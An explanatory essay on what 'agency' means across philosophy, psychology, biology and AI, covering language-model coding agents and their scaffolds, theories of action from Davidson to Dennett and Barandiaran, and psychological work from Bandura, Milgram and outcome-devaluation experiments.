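# Agency in AI: what it means for a system to act on its own

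## What do people mean when they call a system an agent?

An agent is something that acts, and agency is whatever capacity, status or power makes it one. Both words come from the Latin *agere*, to do. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists, lawyers and economists have all built theories on them, and AI researchers have used them for decades. More recently, software companies have started using "agent" for programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks, and that use has spread quickly. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) cites a survey in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI software were exploring or developing AI agents.

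Different fields define "agent" differently, and no definition is generally accepted. Part of the confusion predates AI, because the word has at least five senses in ordinary English.

### Five senses of the word

Chemists call a substance an agent when it has an effect. Peroxide is a bleaching agent, and geologists speak of wind and water as agents of erosion. An agent in this sense doesn't need a mind, a goal or moving parts. Almost everything qualifies, so the label does very little to distinguish one thing from another.

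Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly, for something that acts for reasons. When a woman opens a window because the room is stuffy, we can explain the movement of her arm by her desire for fresh air and her belief that an open window would let it in. A sneeze also moves her body, but it has only a cause, not a reason.

An estate agent or a literary agent acts for someone else, whom lawyers and economists call the principal. They are interested in the relation between the two because the agent holds powers that the principal granted and may have interests that conflict with the principal's. Economists also use "agent" for any decision-maker in a model, even one with no principal, such as a household that maximises its well-being within a budget.

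Sociologists and some psychologists use "agency" to mean power over one's own life. A tenant farmer who cannot leave the land, choose a crop or borrow money has little of it, and gains some when a bank opens in the next village. Sociologists contrast agency with "structure", their word for the class, religion, gender and custom that limit what people can do. Agency in this sense depends as much on a person's circumstances as on their mind, so a prisoner can act for reasons all day and still have very little of it.

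In the newest sense of the word, which comes from software engineers, an agent is a program that chooses its own steps toward a result a person has specified. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way to the destination. Companies disagree about how much choice a program needs to count as an agent.

Several of these senses can seem to fit a single product. Engineers call a travel-booking program an agent because it chooses its own steps. It also books on a customer's behalf, which makes it sound like a travel agent, and an advertisement may promise that it will give customers more agency, meaning more control over their time. None of this settles whether the program acts for reasons, or whether a court would treat it as the customer's representative. Someone who reads that "the agent decided to rebook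 the flight" might take the engineers' claim, which may be true, as support for one of the other claims, which needs a separate argument.

### Agency, autonomy, intelligence and goal-directedness

Goal-directedness, autonomy, intelligence and agency tend to appear together in writing about AI, and people often use one where they mean another. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's behaviour serves to bring about a particular outcome. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without outside direction or approval. Intelligence has no settled definition, but Chai and Railton use it for a flexible capacity to solve many kinds of problem in many kinds of environment, which is close to ordinary usage. The meaning of agency varies by field, as the five senses of the word show, but for comparison with the other three it can be defined minimally as the capacity to act on the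 world.

A system can have some of these properties without others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has narrow intelligence but no agency. Chai and Railton observe that people do not usually count it as an agent, because it takes no action beyond prediction. The larva of a sponge is goal-directed but has hardly any intelligence. It has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A screen saver that draws random patterns in an empty office for months has considerable autonomy but no goal. A person who idly drums her fingers on a table is arguably exercising agency, though the drumming has no purpose.

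Many current AI systems pursue goals without being fully autonomous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are language-model programs that write and run software. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Counting only the successes would therefore overstate how independently the agents worked.

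Chai and Railton doubt that a single scale could capture all this. They propose seven capacities, each of which a system may have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. representing the environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it;
2. having or acquiring goals, and directing resources towards them;
3. assigning expected values to the available behaviours;
4. selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis;
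5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring its own progress;
6. learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened;
7. doing all of this more or less without external control.

Goal-directedness and autonomy are thus two dimensions of agency, and a system can be described by how much it has of each instead of by a single score. Chai and Railton also argue that the capacities belong together in practice, because acting is a way of learning. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, so greater autonomy improved its problem-solving. The scheme is useful for describing systems, but it does not specify how much of which capacity makes a system an agent, and Chai and Railton do not look for a canonical definition that would.

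### How a language-model agent works

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, which lets it continue text it is given. Suppose a programmer pastes an error message into a chatbot and asks what is wrong. The model produces a few paragraphs, perhaps with a corrected line of code, and the exchange is over. The programmer has to copy the correction and run the program to find out whether it works. If the advice was bad, the model receives no sign of that unless the programmer reports it.

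Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a company study of coding agents, defines a language-model agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, builds its test agents the same way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff combine a model with a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools and manages the loop. METR's scaffolds include two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

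Suppose an online shop's website crashes whenever a customer opens an empty basket, and the programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. Before the loop starts, the scaffold assembles a text containing standing instructions from the agent's developer (work only in this folder, delete nothing), the programmer's request, and a list of tools with a note on how to call each one. The tools let the agent search the code, read and edit files, and run commands. The model produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, which the scaffold recognises and carries out.

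1. The model receives the text and outputs a request to run the shop's tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the result to the text: one test fails, with a division by zero in the file that works out average prices.
2. The model receives the longer text and outputs a request to read that file. The code divides the total by the number of items, and an empty basket has none.
3. The model outputs an edit that makes the average zero for an empty basket. The scaffold changes the file.
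4. The model requests the tests again. The crash has gone, but a different test fails, because the page for special offers treats a price of zero as a giveaway.
5. The model outputs a better edit, which returns no price at all, and requests the tests once more. They all pass.
6. The model outputs a short summary with no tool request in it. The scaffold takes this as the end and returns control to the programmer.

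Nobody wrote this sequence down in advance. The system differs from the chatbot because the result of its own action, a failed test after the first edit, changed what it did next.

In the simplest design, the agent's only memory is the growing text. The model retains nothing between calls, and the first edit can influence the second only because the scaffold resends the whole record each time. Models can take in a limited amount of text, so on long tasks many scaffolds have the model summarise older material or write notes to a file for later. Memory matters more as tasks get longer. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts.

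The stopping rule also has several parts. The model may end the run, as it did in the shop; a person may interrupt; or the scaffold may pause for approval before a risky command. METR's scaffolds also limit time and tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, the median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

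*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from METR's November update, that by late 2026 the strongest models, run as agents, could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. That figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, although researchers may have changed what they assigned in the meantime. Agents did less well on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none good enough to use (Faisal, 2026).

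The chatbot and the coding agent can use the same model, and the difference between them is the scaffold. Whether the model is an agent is therefore a different question from whether the model, scaffold and tools together are an agent.

### Six cases

Any definition of agency has to classify real things, and six examples cover most of the range: a rock, a thermostat, a robot vacuum cleaner, a chatbot that answers one question, a coding agent with a task, and an assistant that acts unprompted.

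A rock is an easy case because it moves when something moves it, and physics can explain its whole path without mentioning any outcome the path serves. A rock can break a window, so it is an agent in the chemist's sense of something that produces an effect, but a definition that broad can't distinguish one machine from another.

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off. The mechanism is simple, but people still disagree about whether to call it an agent. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat switches on the heating, which counteracts the cold, so its behaviour serves an outcome. But it follows one fixed rule, and a person chose the temperature. Chai and Railton find that a similar device, the motion-sensitive light switch, has only the most basic dimension of agency, which is a disposition to start a fixed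 response to a stimulus.

Chai and Railton describe a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering at random, starts up from time to time to check for dust, and turns itself on or off accordingly. A speck of dust in a draught might follow the same path across the floor, but only the vacuum's path makes sense as a way of getting something done. They see little reason to deny the vacuum some claim to agency, as long as we keep its limits in mind. The case is hard because the vacuum has several of their seven capacities, each to a small degree, and anyone defining agency has to decide whether that is enough.

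The chatbot poses nearly the opposite problem, since it may draw on more knowledge than a vacuum cleaner could use but stops after one answer. That answer could count as an act, because telling somebody something is an act when a person does it, and the answer can change what the reader does next. One can also describe the answer as only a prediction of text, which would put the chatbot in the same category as AlphaFold.

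A coding agent fits the engineers' sense of the word almost by construction, but the other senses are harder to apply. In the shop example, the programmer supplied the goal. Chai and Railton point out that people usually set the end goals of present AI systems, which can choose only sub-goals and plans, whereas humans and other animals also form and revise their own end goals. Definitions differ on whether this difference matters, and on whether a run of tests and edits, however apt, amounts to acting for reasons.

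Assistants that act unprompted are also hard to classify. Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mail and calendar. An airline emails to cancel a flight, and the assistant reserves a seat on the next one before the user has opened the message. The assistant was proactive, meaning it started a useful action that nobody had requested. Yet people installed it and wrote its standing instructions, and the email triggered the program, much as a drop in temperature triggers a thermostat. To classify the assistant, we have to decide how general or how old an instruction must be before an action taken under it counts as the system's own.

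## What turns a movement into an action?

A man who swings his arm out to hail a taxi has acted, but if his arm swings out because a passer-by knocked his elbow, he hasn't done anything. Most philosophers since the 1950s have looked for the difference in the person's mind. Others have looked at how the movement unfolds, at what helps an observer predict it, or at what keeps the moving thing in existence. These approaches give very different answers about animals and machines.

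### Beliefs and desires as causes

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) shaped the modern debate. Both philosophers explained action in terms of intentional action, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception. Suppose a woman comes home, turns on the light and so alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. For Anscombe and Davidson, her turning on the light and her alerting the burglar are the same event under different descriptions. She didn't mean to alert anyone, but alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the event is intentional under at least one description, turning on the light. If she had stumbled against the switch, the light would still have alerted the burglar, but turning it on would not have been an action.

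Anscombe and Davidson also held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason. Like Aristotle, they set out a reason as a short argument. One premise gives the agent's goal (to see the room), and another gives the agent's idea of how to reach it (this switch turns on the light). Davidson matched these premises to a desire and a belief. Unlike Anscombe, he claimed that the desire and the belief cause the movement.

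Davidson argued that people often have more reasons for an act than they act on. A man may know that opening a window will freshen the room and also annoy a colleague who feels the cold, and he may want both results. Both reasons would justify the act, so if he opens the window only for the air, justification can't explain why that was the reason he acted on. Davidson answered that only the man's desire for fresh air caused him to open the window.

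In the standard theory that grew out of this work, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. It is intentional if mental states that make sense of it also cause it in the right way. Most of the theory's defenders require the agent to have real inner states that represent its goals and circumstances. Davidson argued in 1982 that only creatures with language have such states, which would exclude nearly all animals.

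Philosophers have found it hard to say what "in the right way" means. In 1973 Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands slip. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go on purpose, and arguably he did not act at all.

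Philosophers call such a route from mind to movement a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also happen outside the body. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew was acting, since he was driving on purpose, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Requiring events to follow the agent's plan handles this case fairly well. It doesn't help with the climber, because people loosen their grip directly, without a plan for how to do it.

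Davidson doubted that anyone could specify the right kind of causation, and he suggested that the theory gives only necessary conditions for agency. Alvin Goldman thought the question was one for science. Others tried to answer it. Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1979, roughly, that the movement must depend on the intention in detail. If the climber had decided to loosen just one finger, a hand under his control would have done so, but his shaking hands would have dropped the rope anyway. Peacocke's proposal shifts attention from what starts a movement to what controls it, though neither his proposal nor the others have settled the matter.

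### Guidance, agent causation and plans

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued against the idea that an action differs from a mere movement only in its causes, which would mean that the two need not differ while they are happening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, he objected that the standard theory leaves out the agent's guidance during the action. In his own account, an action is a purposive movement that the agent guides. Guidance need not involve constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may leave the controls alone because he is content with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car because he can intervene if it drifts.

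Frankfurt thought the difference between raising an arm and having somebody lift it also exists in spiders. When a spider walks, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider doesn't move them. Frankfurt also thought that concepts such as intention and reason don't apply to spiders, so the difference can't depend on them.

The argument depends on that assumption about spiders. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of university teaching notes, questions it by citing Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross's work on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when the route hides the prey from view, which looks much like planning. Frankfurt could answer by using a simpler animal, if there is one that clearly acts and clearly has no intentions.

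Frankfurt faces a harder problem in saying whose guidance counts. When the light fades, a mechanism in the body widens a person's pupils. The widening serves a purpose, but the person doesn't do it. Frankfurt ruled out such cases by requiring that the guidance come from the agent rather than from a mechanism inside the agent. He did not fully explain what makes guidance the agent's own, which is much of what we want to know about agency.

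Defenders of agent causation have a similar worry about the standard theory. If beliefs and desires cause our actions, and earlier events caused those beliefs and desires, a person can seem to be merely the place where this happens. Chisholm and, more recently, Timothy O'Connor therefore argued that the person, as a lasting thing and not a series of events, causes the action directly. C. D. Broad objected that a person who exists all day cannot explain why an action happened at noon. Davidson thought that calling the agent the cause explained nothing. Most philosophers of action side with the critics. Alfred Mele answers the original worry by saying that the agent is simply the human being who acts, and that this human being does not disappear when we describe the action's mental causes.

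Michael Bratman accepted that mental states cause actions but thought beliefs and desires weren't enough to explain them. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treated intentions as a separate kind of state that makes up plans. If a woman decides in March to run a marathon in October, her intention settles the matter, whereas a desire to run would leave it open. The intention also means she has to work out things like when to train, and it rules out a holiday in the week of the race. She can fill in the details later. Bratman later argued that people also have policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons, and that these policies help to keep a person's life coherent over time. When people follow these policies, he said, they direct their own actions rather than just acting on a passing urge.

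He called this "full-blown agency", which suggests that there are lesser kinds. As Mele pointed out, the standard theory is meant to explain intentional action, so the fact that it leaves out self-government is no objection to it. A dog that digs up a bone may act intentionally without any policy about its desires.

### The intentional stance

If agency depends on beliefs and desires, we need a way to tell what has them. Daniel Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has them if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking what he calls the intentional stance. This means treating the system as rational, working out what it should believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. We can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and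 will choose a good move. For Dennett, there is no further fact about whether a system we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as having beliefs and desires. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) describes his thermostat as closing its switch because it perceived that the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Many philosophers found this absurd. If such a simple device can have beliefs and desires, the difference between it and a person seems to lie only in how we choose to talk about them.

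Dennett replied that the stance should not extend to a lectern, because describing it as wanting to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know. He accepted the thermostat only as a very minor case, and said that an intentional system of any interest needs "a great deal of structural and processing complexity". He also held that we can choose any stance, but its success depends on whether the thing's behaviour in fact shows the patterns that the stance picks out. He allowed that a very simple mechanical explanation of a thing's behaviour can count against describing it in terms of beliefs.

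Bennett, who largely agreed with Dennett, thought this last point should be a strict rule. He proposed a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. His example is an animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The same stimulus always produces the same movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Another animal might dig, chase or climb in response to quite different sights and smells. If these episodes share only the fact that what the animal did could get it food, we need the idea of getting food to see the pattern.

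The thermostat fails this test because one mechanical rule covers everything it does. Bennett's condition also gives Dennett a better defence than Dennett's own argument, which he sometimes used, that we often don't know the mechanism. If ignorance were the only justification for attributing beliefs to a machine, we could no longer justify doing so once we understood its wiring. However, unity comes in degrees, and Bennett did not say how much is enough. Researchers have since turned the intentional stance into formal measures of goal-directedness.

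### Agency in a bacterium

All these accounts start from minds, or at least from treating things as if they had minds. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde started from living cells instead. They complained that definitions of agents in AI and robotics rely on words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal", which are as hard to define as "agent". They proposed that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they drew three conditions, which they called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

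Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards food. It swims by rotating its flagella, which are thin tails, and turns by changing the direction of rotation. When the sugar concentration around it is rising, it turns less often, so on average it drifts towards the food. It registers only whether the concentration is going up or down, and has no map of its surroundings.

Individuality means that the system itself, not an observer, draws the boundary between the system and its environment. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on forever. A bacterium draws its own boundary because its chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together so that they can continue.

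By interactional asymmetry Barandiaran and colleagues mean that the agent is the source of its activity. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still controls its flight with slight movements of its wings. They also considered statistical measures of influence. These would struggle to tell a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because gravity governs both descents. They settled on a weaker idea, that an agent can sometimes change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They write it as follows:

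dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, because each state changes in a way that depends on both. The equation for p, which represents some of the conditions in Q, breaks the symmetry because it describes p changing over a period T as a result of the agent's own state. The diver changes p by pushing off from the cliff, and the bacterium changes it by adjusting how often its flagella change direction. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as part of a state, so the equations still depend partly on the observer.

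The last condition, normativity, is there because a system can be a well-defined individual and the source of its movements without acting. Their example is the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease. The tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an attempt at anything, so it can't succeed or fail. The bacterium's swimming can fail, if it carries the cell away from the sugar it needs. They compare five cases:

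| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell in passive osmosis (water crossing its membrane) | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
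| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues base norms on self-maintenance because they could not find them anywhere else in nature. The laws of physics don't provide any, since a planet cannot fail to obey gravity. An observer can judge a system by some standard, but that standard belongs to the observer. They needed something about the system itself that makes one outcome better for it than another, and they quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". A bacterium, for example, is always close to breaking down. Its reactions stop unless it keeps taking in matter and energy, so some conditions are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching.

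William James had already rejected this kind of argument in 1890. In a passage quoted in *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007), he argued that survival becomes a standard for an animal's organs only when some intelligence, the animal's own or an onlooker's, treats it as one. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a cell's dependence on sugar is a fact about the cell, not an onlooker's opinion. But the fact that a cell will die without sugar does not obviously mean that it *ought* to get some, and their account needs that step.

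The account is also demanding for machines. A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its dock when the battery is low, but it doesn't need to recharge to keep existing. If it never reached the dock, its motor and casing would still be there next week, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. People also chose the standard it works to, a clean floor. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only meets norms imposed from outside is not a good model of agency.

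They say explicitly that agency does not require metabolism, and they suggest that a robot might qualify if its habits or patterns of behaviour sustained themselves in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore goes too far when it takes their view to mean that artificial systems cannot have even minimal agency. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive.

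### Machines, plants and animals

In *Machines, plants and animals* (1999), Fred Dretske argued that survival is not enough and that an agent's thoughts have to explain what it does. "It is not enough to be a thinker and a doer", he wrote (quoted in Bauer). One of his examples is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it does this to attract pollinators, but Dretske objected that it would change colour whether or not any came.

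The gilia must have some internal state that tracks the season and triggers the change, just as a thermostat has a state that tracks the temperature and triggers the heating. In Dretske's view, both lack learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, likes the taste, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes the pecking partly because it occurred when red pellets were in view in the past. Dretske considers it a belief about pellets that controls behaviour through its content for this reason. An engineer made the connection between state and behaviour in the thermostat, and natural selection made it in the gilia over many generations.

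Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin concedes that it isn't enough to reply that plants and thermostats would otherwise qualify. A better answer may be that a learner becomes partly independent of whatever first shaped it. Because Dretske requires learning, he would not count a bacterium that swims towards sugar by inherited machinery alone as an agent, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues would.

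Butlin objects that a learning requirement alone counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it formed internal patterns that correlated with pictures of pandas, for example, and these patterns came to produce the label "panda". This meets Dretske's conditions, though AlexNet pursues no goal. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must learn to produce outputs because of what they make possible later, as a game-playing program does when it gives up points now to reach a better position. Dretske concluded in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about artificial networks that learn.

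Whether a thermostat acts depends on which account of action we choose. The standard theory, as most of its defenders understand it, requires mental states that represent a goal and cause the movement, and few of them would say a thermostat has any. Frankfurt requires that the agent guide the movement. A thermostat corrects the temperature, but it is doubtful that it contains anything more than a mechanism. Dennett requires that it be useful to predict the thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and a thermostat just about meets that requirement. Barandiaran and colleagues require self-maintenance, which a thermostat's activity doesn't provide, since the device lasts just as long if the house stays cold.

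## How do psychologists define and measure agency?

Psychologists have focused less than philosophers on what makes a movement an action, and more on finding something they can measure. They use the word "agency" for at least four things: the ability to direct one's own life, behaviour that depends on the value of its result, the feeling of controlling a movement, and the impression that something else is an agent. These can occur separately. People sometimes feel that they caused a movement someone else made, and most people who watch a cartoon triangle chase a circle see a purpose that isn't there.

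### Directing one's own life

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, developed one of the best-known accounts of human agency. To be an agent, according to Bandura (2007), in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, is "to influence intentionally one's functioning and life circumstances". He gave agency four core properties, which a man who decides to learn to swim at fifty can illustrate:

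- **Intentionality.** He forms an intention that includes a plan, such as taking lessons on Tuesday evenings.
- **Forethought.** He sets a goal and pictures the likely results, and the thought of swimming in the sea next summer gets him to the pool in January.
- **Self-reactiveness.** He holds himself to a standard, so he is pleased when he goes and annoyed with himself when he doesn't.
- **Self-reflectiveness.** He considers whether he is any good at this and whether it is worth doing, and changes his approach if necessary.

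A decade later, Bandura (2017), in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, listed only three properties and treated making plans as part of forethought. He also explained how a goal can guide behaviour before it is reached. The man's picture of next summer's swim can cause him to act now, although the swim itself can't because it hasn't happened yet. In Davidson's account, desires and beliefs also cause actions in the present, but Bandura set a much higher standard because he also expected agents to examine their own thinking and conduct. Bandura thought these capacities for self-direction made humans unique.

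Albert Bandura considered self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can bring about the results they want, the most important part of agency. Without it, he argued, people have little reason to start anything difficult or to keep going. Psychologists measure self-efficacy with questionnaires on which people rate, often from 0 to 100, how sure they are that they could do specific things, such as exercising when tired. These ratings measure people's beliefs about their agency, which can be wrong, so an overconfident beginner may score higher than a cautious expert.

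Bandura also distinguished three modes of agency. People exercise personal agency when they act for themselves, collective agency when they pool their efforts, and proxy agency when they get someone with more power or knowledge to act for them. He was writing about influence over other people, but proxy agency extends easily to software. A traveller who has an assistant program rebook a flight exercises agency through the program, whether or not the program has any of its own.

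It is harder to say whether a program could have agency in Bandura's sense. The coding agent that fixed the shop's website ran the tests, found that its first edit had broken something, and tried another, which looks like planning and self-correction. But Bandura used "self-reactiveness" to mean satisfaction and self-reproach, and he thought agency involved consciousness. He also criticised theories that model the mind as a network of simple, neuron-like units, because they describe input, processing and output and leave the agent out. He was objecting to them as theories of people, but anyone who accepts the objection has a reason to doubt that a language model, which is a network of this general kind, could be an agent in his sense.

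Personality psychologists often use "agency" in a narrower sense that goes back to David Bakan's *The Duality of Human Existence* (1966). Bakan paired agency, the tendency to protect, assert and expand oneself as an individual, with communion, the tendency to join with others. Researchers measure the two by having people rate themselves or others on traits such as "assertive" and "ambitious" for agency, and "warm" and "helpful" for communion. By this measure, a domineering person has more agency than a shy one, even if both do everything on purpose. Bandura called the opposition between agency and communion a false dichotomy, since people can use their belief in their own abilities to help others, as Gandhi did. The two disagree less than it seems, because Bakan was describing what people strive for, and thought a good life needed both tendencies, while Bandura was describing the capacity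 to strive for anything.

### Milgram's agentic state

Stanley Milgram used "agentic" to mean almost the opposite of what Bandura meant by it. *The Perils of Obedience* describes Milgram's experiments at Yale, in which a volunteer played a teacher and was told to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks rose in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor who received no shocks, but he complained, then screamed, then fell silent. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Psychiatrists had predicted that about one person in a thousand would reach the highest shock, but 25 of the 40 volunteers in the first experiment did.

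To test whether the volunteers enjoyed hurting people, Milgram ran a version of the experiment in which they chose the voltage themselves. The average fell below 60 volts, and 38 of the 40 never went above 150. He concluded that an obedient person comes to see himself as "the instrument for carrying out another person's wishes" and so stops feeling responsible for what he does. He later called this the agentic state and contrasted it with autonomy, in which people direct their own behaviour.

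Psychologists still disagree about whether the volunteers were in such a state. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) defends Milgram but also sets out the evidence against him. Fully obedient volunteers, asked afterwards to divide up the responsibility, assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Three of the experimenter's four standard prompts were closer to requests and usually worked, but volunteers refused when they heard the only clear order, "You have no other choice, you must go on". That is odd if they had become instruments of the experimenter's will. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may have blamed themselves only in hindsight, and that the order broke a promise that they could leave at any time.

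Critics argue that the volunteers cooperated because they believed in the experiment. *Shock Treatment* supports this view with historical research on Adolf Eichmann. Milgram, following Hannah Arendt, had taken Eichmann for a bureaucrat doing his job, but historians have since found that he and others like him knew what they were doing, believed in it, and showed initiative in carrying it out.

Grzyb and Dolinski also ran their own milder experiment, which stopped at 150 volts. They reasoned that people who had first taught the learner would feel partly responsible for his mistakes and would obey less. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 who had only tested him, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had taught him did need significantly more prompting. But the researchers didn't measure how responsible anyone felt, so we can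 learn little from the result about whether the agentic state was the reason.

Software companies call a program "agentic" when it works with little supervision, which is much closer to Bandura's usage than to Milgram's. The coding agent shares something with both because it chooses its own steps but carries out another person's wishes. Carrying out those wishes isn't enough to put it in Milgram's agentic state, which is a change in how a person sees their own responsibility.

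### Goals and habits

Psychologists who study animal learning call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on the animal wanting a result and expecting the behaviour to produce it, and habitual if a cue triggers it whether or not the animal still wants the result. Dretske's bird learned to peck at red pellets because it liked the taste. It may now peck because it wants a pellet and expects pecking to get one, or the sight of red may trigger the pecking whether or not the bird still likes pellets.

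Both kinds of pecking can look exactly the same. To tell them apart, researchers use the outcome-devaluation test:

1. **Train.** A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever produces sugar pellets.
2. **Devalue the reward.** Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by giving it an injection that makes it ill after it has eaten some.
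3. **Test without reward.** The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer produces anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

The last step must leave out the pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty, and might stop for that reason alone. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are no longer good. A rat that presses less than an untreated rat is therefore acting on what it expects the lever to bring and how much it wants that, while one that presses just as much appears to be acting from habit.

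Adams and Dickinson introduced the illness version in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They also gave their rats a second food that didn't depend on the lever, to compare rats that illness had made averse to the food they worked for with rats it had made averse to the other food. The first group pressed less, so general sickness or loss of appetite couldn't explain the difference.

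The same animal can move from goal-directed control to habit. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some practised for two days on the final training schedule and others for seven. Each mouse could drink its fill of the flavour it had worked for before one test, and of the other flavour before another test. The mice with less training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for. The mice with more training pressed about equally often in both tests.

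Manusky and colleagues then reversed the rule, so that the drink came every 20 seconds by itself and pressing the lever delayed it. The heavily trained mice kept pressing and so got fewer drinks. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region important for habits. Heavily trained mice then began responding to the drink's value again, which suggests that they had never forgotten what the lever did. Whether a lever press is goal-directed therefore depends on the animal's training and which brain system is in control at the time, as well as the kind of animal.

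Researchers have had trouble producing the same change in people. In one early experiment, volunteers who trained for three days kept working for a snack they were sick of, while those who trained for one day cut back. Three later studies failed to replicate this. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) tried again with 107 students, using money instead of food. The researchers devalued one of two rewards by telling the students that it now meant losing money. Students trained for one day and those trained for three both cut back sharply on the response that lost them money, with no significant difference between them. When the researchers sorted the students by how much each had adjusted, 77% of those with three days' training fell into the more responsive group, compared with 56% of those with one day, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

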